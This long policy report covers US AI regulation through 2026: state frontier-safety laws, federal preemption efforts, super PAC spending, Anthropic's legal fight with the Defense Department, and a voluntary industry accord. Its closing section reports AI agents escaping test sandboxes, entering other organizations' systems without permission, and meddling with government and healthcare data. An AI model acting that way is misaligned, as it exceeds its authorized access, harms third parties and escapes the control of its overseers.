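California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report on the safety of each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed about a week after Trump's order, also requires large developers to publish safety plans. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident and sets up a state office to oversee them.

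Both laws use the withdrawn federal rule's threshold of 10^26 computing operations, and their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Few startups come close to either figure. Unlike the federal rule, the state laws require developers to publish much of the information.

Most state AI laws deal with subjects unrelated to frontier safety, such as deepfakes. A measure against state AI laws in general would affect these laws too.

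### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

In 2025 Republicans tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's main tax and spending bill. They used reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster but allows only provisions that affect the budget. The Senate version therefore tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband money, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* describes.

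Microsoft and Meta had made the moratorium their top priority, and two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Governors of both parties spent weeks criticizing it (Associated Press' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025)). Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, and then backed out. Blackburn and Democrat Maria Cantwell of Washington offered the amendment that removed the moratorium on July 1, during a voting session that lasted 27 hours, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

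Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Once Blackburn had abandoned the compromise, the moratorium was going to lose, and its supporters had little reason to go on record for it. Cruz himself voted to remove it. But the result showed that few senators would publicly defend preemption when Congress offered no federal rule to replace the state laws.

That fall, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill instead. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected. Trump signed his order the following week.

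### What Trump ordered

Trump's stated aim in the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), is a "minimally burdensome" national policy. He gave several agencies a role in it.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline | Possible effect on a state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | Attorney General | January 10, 2026 | A court could strike the law down |
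| List of "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | None directly, but it can lead to a lawsuit or a loss of funds |
| Notice on leftover broadband money | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | States with listed laws become ineligible |
| Review of discretionary grants | All agencies | None | A state may have to promise not to enforce the law |
| Proceeding on a reporting standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the list | A federal standard could preempt the law |
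| Statement on deceptive AI outputs | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11, 2026 | Companies could argue that existing federal law already preempts it |

The broadband money comes from BEAD, a federal program for connecting homes. States on the list would lose access to the BEAD money that isn't for building networks. The condition on other grants could matter more, because a state that wanted one might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while it received the money. Companies could then ignore the law even though the state had not repealed it.

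Trump singled out only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination," which he said might force AI models to give false results. The FTC's task follows from this theory, since a state that makes a model change a truthful answer is arguably requiring deception, which federal law forbids. The argument hardly applies to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither law dictates what a model should answer.

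Two other parts of the order are a greater threat to the frontier laws because they concern disclosure, which is most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. Commerce had to list state laws that may force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and the FCC had to consider a disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.

The order's exemptions limit only the bill that Trump told his advisers to draft for Congress. The task force can still sue over a child safety law, and the Commerce Department can still list one, even though child safety is exempt. The other exemptions cover AI computing and data center infrastructure (except for general permitting reforms) and the way state governments buy and use AI. Frontier safety is not named, but officials can add other topics.

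### Why the order cannot cancel a state law

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law, but an executive order is an instruction to federal officials, not an act of Congress. An order can override state rules when a statute gives the president that power, but Congress has passed no such statute for AI. Developers in California therefore still have to obey SB 53 unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

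The task force's arguments vary in strength. Trump complained that some states regulate beyond their borders, but it is hard to argue that a state AI law is invalid just because it affects companies in other states. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, although most of the farms were elsewhere.

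The First Amendment argument is more promising. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and other contested categories. A developer might similarly object to having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. A state would find it easier to defend a requirement to report model theft confidentially, because that is closer to the factual reporting that governments already require from many industries.

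The agencies face limits too. Congress created the FCC to regulate communications by wire and radio, so its power over AI models is doubtful. An FTC policy statement explains how the agency reads the law, but a judge can read the law differently. Agencies can add conditions to grants only where Congress has allowed it, so Trump told Commerce to restrict the broadband money only as far as federal law permits.

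Still, the order could discourage states from regulating AI even if the federal government never wins in court. A small state has to pay lawyers to defend its law, and its governor may not want to risk a highway or research grant over an AI bill that few voters have heard of.

### David Sacks's post and his investments

Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, pressed for the order as Trump's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. The order required the task force, the FCC, the FTC, the agencies reviewing grants and, in making its list, Commerce to consult that office. Sacks and Kratsios were also to write the proposal for Congress.

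Sacks was a "special government employee," a status for temporary expert advisers. He took no salary and remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he cofounded. The law limits such employees to 130 days of work in any 12 months, which is half a year's work at five days a week. Sacks had wanted to split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. In a September 2025 letter posted on Senator Warren's website, lawmakers asked him how many days he had served and warned that staying past the limit would raise further ethics concerns.

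A criminal statute normally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. The White House can waive the ban if the employee's financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the work. Sacks received two waivers in March 2025, according to the New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). The waivers said that he had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets, and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his service.

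Sacks had sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report. The Times counted at least 449, a figure that Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* cites in calling for his resignation. The number of stakes is a poor measure of the conflict, because almost any software company now has some tie to AI and many of the stakes may be small. Their total value and Sacks's own share of it would be much more useful.

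The Times concluded that Sacks "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his role, which Sacks denied (Fortune, 2025). He hired a defamation law firm to write to the newspaper, which stood by its reporting. On his podcast, *All-In*, he said that he had sold positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that serving had "cost me a lot of money." He added that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers.

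Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis, and compared them to a pardon in advance. Clark and Sacks could both be partly right. Sacks may have lost money by selling shares early and still own others that gain value from the policies he supports. The waivers let him legally work on those policies but didn't remove his financial interest in them.

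That interest gave him less reason to oppose the frontier safety laws than one might expect. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to a handful of very large developers, and Sacks had sold his stakes in at least two of them. Craft Ventures mostly invests in younger companies. A broad law like Colorado's, which covers businesses that use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, is more likely to affect those companies. Trump's decision to single out Colorado would fit a financial motive on Sacks's part, but it fits equally well with the industry's public argument that state rules hurt startups.

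Sacks left the post on March 26, 2026. He told Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had ended, Bose reported for Reuters. He and Kratsios now lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). The council can only make recommendations, but its members include Mark Zuckerberg and Marc Andreessen.

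Sacks's influence does not seem to depend on the title. In September 2026, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) described him as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to the president. The same month, Sacks told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). A White House spokesman told Basu that Trump listens to a variety of experts and that his open line to technology leaders has widened the country's lead.

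### How much Sacks and the companies shaped the order

Sacks probably influenced the order. According to NPR, the administration had shelved the idea the first few times he argued for it. Congress had rejected it, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, went to Mar-a-Lago to lobby against Sacks's policies. Trump signed the order after Sacks kept proposing it, despite objections from Trump's own supporters, which suggests that Sacks was not just telling him what he already wanted to hear.

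OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had also lobbied for months to override state laws. They got much of what they asked for, but that is weaker evidence of their influence, since Sacks shared their view and might have proposed the order without them.

Donations explain less of the order. The Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc. three months before the order, and OpenAI wanted relief from state laws. But Sacks and Kratsios had supported the moratorium before that gift, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already proposed steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. The gift was therefore not the source of the idea, though it may have helped sustain support for it after the Senate vote.

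### What Congress and the states did in 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress the legislative framework that the order had called for. In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts had a more detailed draft, dated June 4. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have preempted state laws for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have undergone audits twice a year.

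House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft offered much more than the 2025 moratorium, which had no federal safety rules, but its critics would not give up a wide range of state laws in exchange for audits of four companies.

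Obernolte and Trahan then proposed a narrower trade in their FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, which covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption," which would let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text was not yet public.

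Suppose a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York required a report within 72 hours. If the federal rule were a ceiling, it would override New York's deadline, and every developer would have 15 days. If it were a floor, New York could keep its deadline, and developers operating there would have to meet it. A floor guarantees a minimum in states without their own law, but it gives companies little of the uniformity they have been asking for.

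States kept passing AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for large technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. In 2026 the CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut, first at a committee hearing and then in a letter asking Governor Ned Lamont to veto it. Lamont, a Democrat, signed the bill knowing that the administration was threatening to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

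Colorado became the test case in court, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* (2026). A ruling on Colorado's law might not settle much for California or New York, because a judge could bar a state from regulating how models treat protected groups and still let other states require incident reports.

### The super PACs on each side

AI companies and investors also tried to elect a Congress that would preempt state laws, mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. It started in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote, with about $100 million, and supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman were also among the largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan,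 2026). Basu reports that Sacks gave his blessing to a midterm operation of more than $100 million meant to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favored tougher rules.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the money not go to elections. That condition has some value, but money for a group's other work can free up other donors' money for campaigns.

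Axios put the pro-safety groups' spending at around $50 million in October 2026. A tracker run by the writer Molly White counted $79 million from AI super PACs on both sides in races for 68 House and Senate seats. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of spending, but they suggest Leading the Future did not vastly outspend its opponents in congressional races.

The two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who coauthored the RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. This was 42% of their primary spending, by Sledge's count from federal records. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to defeat Bores, and Public First spent more than that to support him.

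Bores lost in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an author of the law it disliked without electing a clear opponent of such laws. It may still have deterred other state legislators if they concluded that writing an AI safety bill would bring millions of dollars in attack ads. Few of them can count on a rival network to spend even more in their defense.

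### The November results

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. According to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, most Republicans in close races who had support from either AI network lost.

Leading the Future's largest effort in a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on Republican Darline Graham's Senate campaign. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the network's other general election money went to safe seats. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. A high overall win rate would therefore be very weak evidence that the spending worked, since the candidates in safe seats would have won without it.

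White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. That result mostly reflects crypto spending, however. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million to crypto groups, including $64 million spent in a failed attempt to keep Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate.

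Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." The losses probably had more to do with party than with AI policy. One super PAC's reputation is unlikely to be the main reason a Republican loses a Senate race in South Carolina, and the Republicans Public First backed did badly too. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voters' anger over data centers helped some Democrats, but that anger is hard to separate from anger about prices and about Trump. Still, the industry's money failed to overcome the backlash. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

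Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, enough to frighten a candidate in a primary. But it now has to persuade a Democratic Congress to override state laws, and many of the members who oppose an override have just won their seats.

### One national standard, or none

The best case for a national standard starts with the fact that a frontier model is the same product in every state. A developer will not train one version for California and another for Texas, so the strictest large state can end up setting policy for people who never voted for its legislators. Federal officials also know things that state officials don't, because intelligence agencies track foreign hackers who try to steal models and the Commerce Department's testing center has experience with dangerous capabilities. A federal office that received every incident report could spot a pattern that several state offices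 would miss. Congress could also require more than the states have, such as outside audits.

The industry's usual arguments are less convincing against the frontier laws. Andreessen called a patchwork of 50 state laws "a startup killer," but SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt nearly all startups from their main duties. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, an estimate that rests on the group's own assumptions. But an accounting firm is unlikely to decide against buying an AI tool because the developer has to report safety incidents to California.

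The argument against preempting state laws without a federal standard is that frontier developers would have no binding safety rules designed for them. If courts struck down SB 53 and the RAISE Act now, the companies would still have their own policies, voluntary government testing and any commitments they had made to the White House. People could sue over fraud or negligence, but usually only after the harm had happened, and no official could fine a company simply for hiding a dangerous incident.

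Congress has had years to fill the gap and has not, though supporters of preemption can argue that it would. The 2025 moratorium would have lasted ten years, and ChatGPT was less than three years old when the Senate voted on it. Trump's order lets the task force challenge state disclosure laws before the FCC has decided whether to propose a federal disclosure standard.

The argument for a national standard therefore mainly supports passing one, and gives little reason to remove the state laws first. Those laws also make a federal bill possible. Developers have a reason to accept audits required by Congress if they get relief from state laws in return, as the June draft offered. If the task force won that relief in court, developers would have much less reason to accept the audits.

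## Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, helped pay for the campaign against the industry's super PACs and opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The immediate cause was a contract dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Most AI companies have tried to stay on good terms with the administration, so the dispute helps show what happens to a company that openly refuses one of its demands.

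### Two limits in a defense contract

Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a good working relationship between the agencies and Anthropic. The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

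Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare," in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

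In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, not only Anthropic's.

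Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run a weapon without a human, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. An agency can legally buy commercial data about Americans, for example, and a model could combine it into profiles of millions of people.

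The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. The dispute was therefore mostly about who sets the limits on these uses. The department refused to let a supplier write them into a contract, and Anthropic was unwilling to rely on the department's current intentions, which a later secretary could change.

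Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The designation would have treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, whereas using the Act would have treated it as essential. Amodei answered publicly on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

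### What a supply chain risk designation does

Congress created the first of these designations in 2010 because it worried that foreign suppliers could slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The department's 2012 instructions describe the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls its use against Anthropic unprecedented.

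A designation lets the department exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive computer systems, including as a subcontractor. It does not stop other agencies from buying the product or defense contractors from using it for unrelated work.

In a post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before Hegseth's deadline passed, Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY." Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

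Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have required an airline that carries troops to stop using Claude to answer customers' emails. It would also have covered Amazon and Google, which do business with the military and supply much of Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic could hardly have survived full enforcement. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorized this part of the ban.

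On March 3 Hegseth made formal determinations under two separate supply chain laws, and the Defense Department soon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The State Department, the Treasury and the agency that oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had already acted on Trump's post. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that all the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

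### What the rivals accepted

Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work a few days before the deadline. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Sam Altman said it covered the department's classified network and included two principles much like Anthropic's limits: no domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force. But OpenAI agreed to allow use for all lawful purposes, and its limits referred largely to existing law and department policy. After criticism, OpenAI and the department added more explicit language on domestic surveillance in early March. Google, whose Gemini model had been on GenAI.mil since December 2025, reportedly agreed in April to classified use for any lawful government purpose.

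In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the protections in OpenAI's deal "safety theater." He also wrote that the department disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept its red lines.

These two complaints are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI's protections were weak, it got the deal by accepting terms that Anthropic had refused, and politics is not needed to explain the department's choice. If the protections were as strong as Altman suggested, the department gave OpenAI, whose president had donated $25 million to MAGA Inc., terms it had denied Anthropic. The wording that OpenAI released fits the first explanation better, because a limit that refers to current law gives a supplier little say if the law or the policy changes.

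### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the 2018 law sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The two laws use the same label but define it differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
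| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
| Effect | The designation is permanently blocked | The department can keep excluding Claude |

Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and both officials' orders on March 26. She reasoned mainly that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it worried about the chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, called the decision "a disgrace."

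The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war. Michael's office was therefore partly right to say that the ban stood despite Lin's injunction.

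In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the section 3252 designation did not fit the law, which concerns covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms.

Much of her ruling concerns a four-page memo by Michael, the only analysis behind the designation. The memo is dated March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic submitted evidence that a model running on the department's systems does not change and that the company cannot access it, and the government did not dispute this evidence. The department also tests each new model before using it.

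The government then made a narrower argument, that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. This concern has some basis, because no developer or customer can fully inspect what a large model has learned. However, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. The only difference it could cite was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, which Michael's memo attributed partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

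Lin found other signs that the security rationale was a pretext. Michael emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, to say that they were "very close" to a deal. The regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. Although the law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures, the record contained no discussion of them.

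The judge ruled for Anthropic only in part, rejecting its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and leaving the department free to end its contracts with the company by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) deferred much more to the department in the same dispute. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, emphasized that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The judges also cited a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. In their view, this left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Katsas's conclusion that officials reasonably feared Anthropic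 "might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the department considered authorized.

The majority rejected the free speech claim because it concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for supporting AI regulation. It also found that notice after the decision was enough, since the 2018 law allows delayed notice in urgent cases.

The two courts drew different conclusions from the same incidents. Lin noted that the best-known refusals happened when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the military operation, but Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection. These incidents are reasonable grounds for testing a product carefully or choosing another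 one, but they are weak evidence that a supplier would manipulate its model against a customer's wishes.

Still, the rulings conflict less than they seem to. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from defense systems, under a law that covers "any person." Lin also considered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which went far beyond anything the D.C. Circuit approved. Party loyalty does not fully explain the split. Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, was appointed by the first President Bush.

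On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), criticizes the majority for using a dictionary to define key terms when the legislative history points to different threats. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. The court had not announced a decision on the request by late November.

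For now, the Defense Department can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other agencies can buy Claude, and contractors can use it in their other work.

### Who should set the limits

The government argues that the president and Congress, not Anthropic, should decide what the military may do, because voters elect them. The argument also has a practical side, since an officer under missile attack cannot wait for a vendor to answer the phone. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

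Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a "mission-critical" supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product.

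This is a good reason for the department to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But this is a much weaker reason to stop the mortgage regulator from using Claude, since Anthropic could not have vetoed any military operation there.

Anthropic's position is also stronger on weapons than on surveillance. Amodei's warning about autonomous weapons mostly gave the customer useful information about the product's limits, as a manufacturer does when it says its engine is unsafe above a certain altitude. His objection to surveillance was partly a judgment that the law is too permissive, which is normally for Congress to decide. But Anthropic left the government free to conduct lawful surveillance and declined only to supply the tool, as private companies generally may unless a law compels them.

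Former military leaders, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union and employees of OpenAI and Google all filed court briefs supporting Anthropic. So did the main technology trade groups, whose members include some of its competitors. One of these groups, CCIA, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. A company that insists on a safety term the government opposes now has to consider that it may lose more than the contract.

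### Did politics explain the treatment?

The contract dispute is enough to explain why the department stopped wanting Claude. Hegseth had imposed one term on every AI supplier, and Anthropic refused it. A company that had given millions to MAGA Inc. might well have lost its contract for refusing the same term.

Earlier hostility is a poor explanation for the break. Amodei had backed Kamala Harris in 2024 and publicly opposed the moratorium in June 2025, and Anthropic's two usage limits were already in place. Officials knew about the company's politics and its terms when the department awarded Anthropic its large agreement in July 2025.

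Relations got worse after that. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would favor it, and in February 2026, two weeks before the ban, the company announced a $20 million donation to the pro-safety side of the midterm campaign. The timing is suspicious, but Hegseth's new contract policy came a month before the donation, and the talks had begun the previous fall.

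Politics better explains the severity of the punishment. A dispute over terms normally ends with the loss of a contract, but here the president banned the company from the whole government and Hegseth tried to cut it off from thousands of private firms. In their posts, both men explained these measures in political language. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "Silicon Valley ideology" and promised a move to a "more patriotic service." Neither post mentions any of the technical dangers that Michael described three days later.

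Lin's finding of retaliation concerns Anthropic's public criticism of the department, not its donations or its lobbying for AI laws. Nothing in her ruling shows that officials considered the donations. The leaked memo in which Amodei blamed politics is evidence only of what he believed.

A better test would be a company friendly to Trump that refused the same term, but no such company is known. Google, a partial comparison, is not among the large MAGA Inc. donors listed earlier, and it kept its defense business after accepting the department's terms. This suggests that a company did not need to give to the super PAC to stay in favor, though Google had courted the administration in other ways.

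Intel's experience suggests a simpler explanation, that officials were using the government's power to press companies for terms they did not want. Commerce officials warned Intel in 2025 that refusing to hand over shares would have consequences, and Intel agreed. Hegseth gave Anthropic a similar warning, but Anthropic refused. Punishing Anthropic publicly would also have discouraged other suppliers from holding out, whatever Anthropic's politics. Its reputation as a political opponent probably made it an easier target and made officials' language harsher.

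### Why Anthropic was soon back at the White House

Trump wrote of Anthropic that the government "will not do business with them again." Seven weeks later, on April 17, Amodei discussed opportunities for collaboration with senior White House officials.

The reason was Mythos, a new model with unusual skill at cybersecurity. Anthropic announced on April 7 that it would use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in important software, after briefing senior officials at several agencies. It also committed substantial resources to this work at no cost to national security customers. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy the model, and treats this as further evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

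Anthropic's relationship with the administration remained uneven. In May, the White House invited the company to the signing of an AI order that Trump then canceled, and in June officials put export controls on its latest models. On September 29, four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Two weeks later it asked for the rehearing, so it had not dropped its case in exchange for better relations.

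The government's need for Anthropic's technology explains the company's return to the White House better than political spending does, since Anthropic was still funding the super PACs' opponents. This limits what other companies can learn from the episode. Anthropic could refuse the Defense Department and be back in the White House within two months because it had a model that officials badly wanted. A smaller supplier with an ordinary product would have had the same legal rights, but it probably couldn't have afforded to fight in two courts or given the White House a reason to call.

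## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and five other companies signed on September 29, 2026, is a voluntary promise of 308 words. The companies will monitor their own models, have outsiders check the monitoring, and report the results to their directors. ("Super Intelligence" here simply means AI. Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term on the same day.)

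### Escaped agents and calls to slow down

Developers test new models in closed-off computer systems, where a model can, for example, practice hacking without harming anyone, but in 2026 some models got out of these systems. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early August OpenAI explained how autonomous agents had coordinated during an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

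*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the companies' agents had meddled with US government websites and healthcare data, among other things. Several of these incidents began in the companies' own safety testing, which weakens the case for letting the companies check themselves. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

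Some of the most prominent warnings came from inside the industry. In September an Anthropic engineer resigned and called for a pause in development to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping human control. Other researchers had also resigned over safety, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman then called for slower development.

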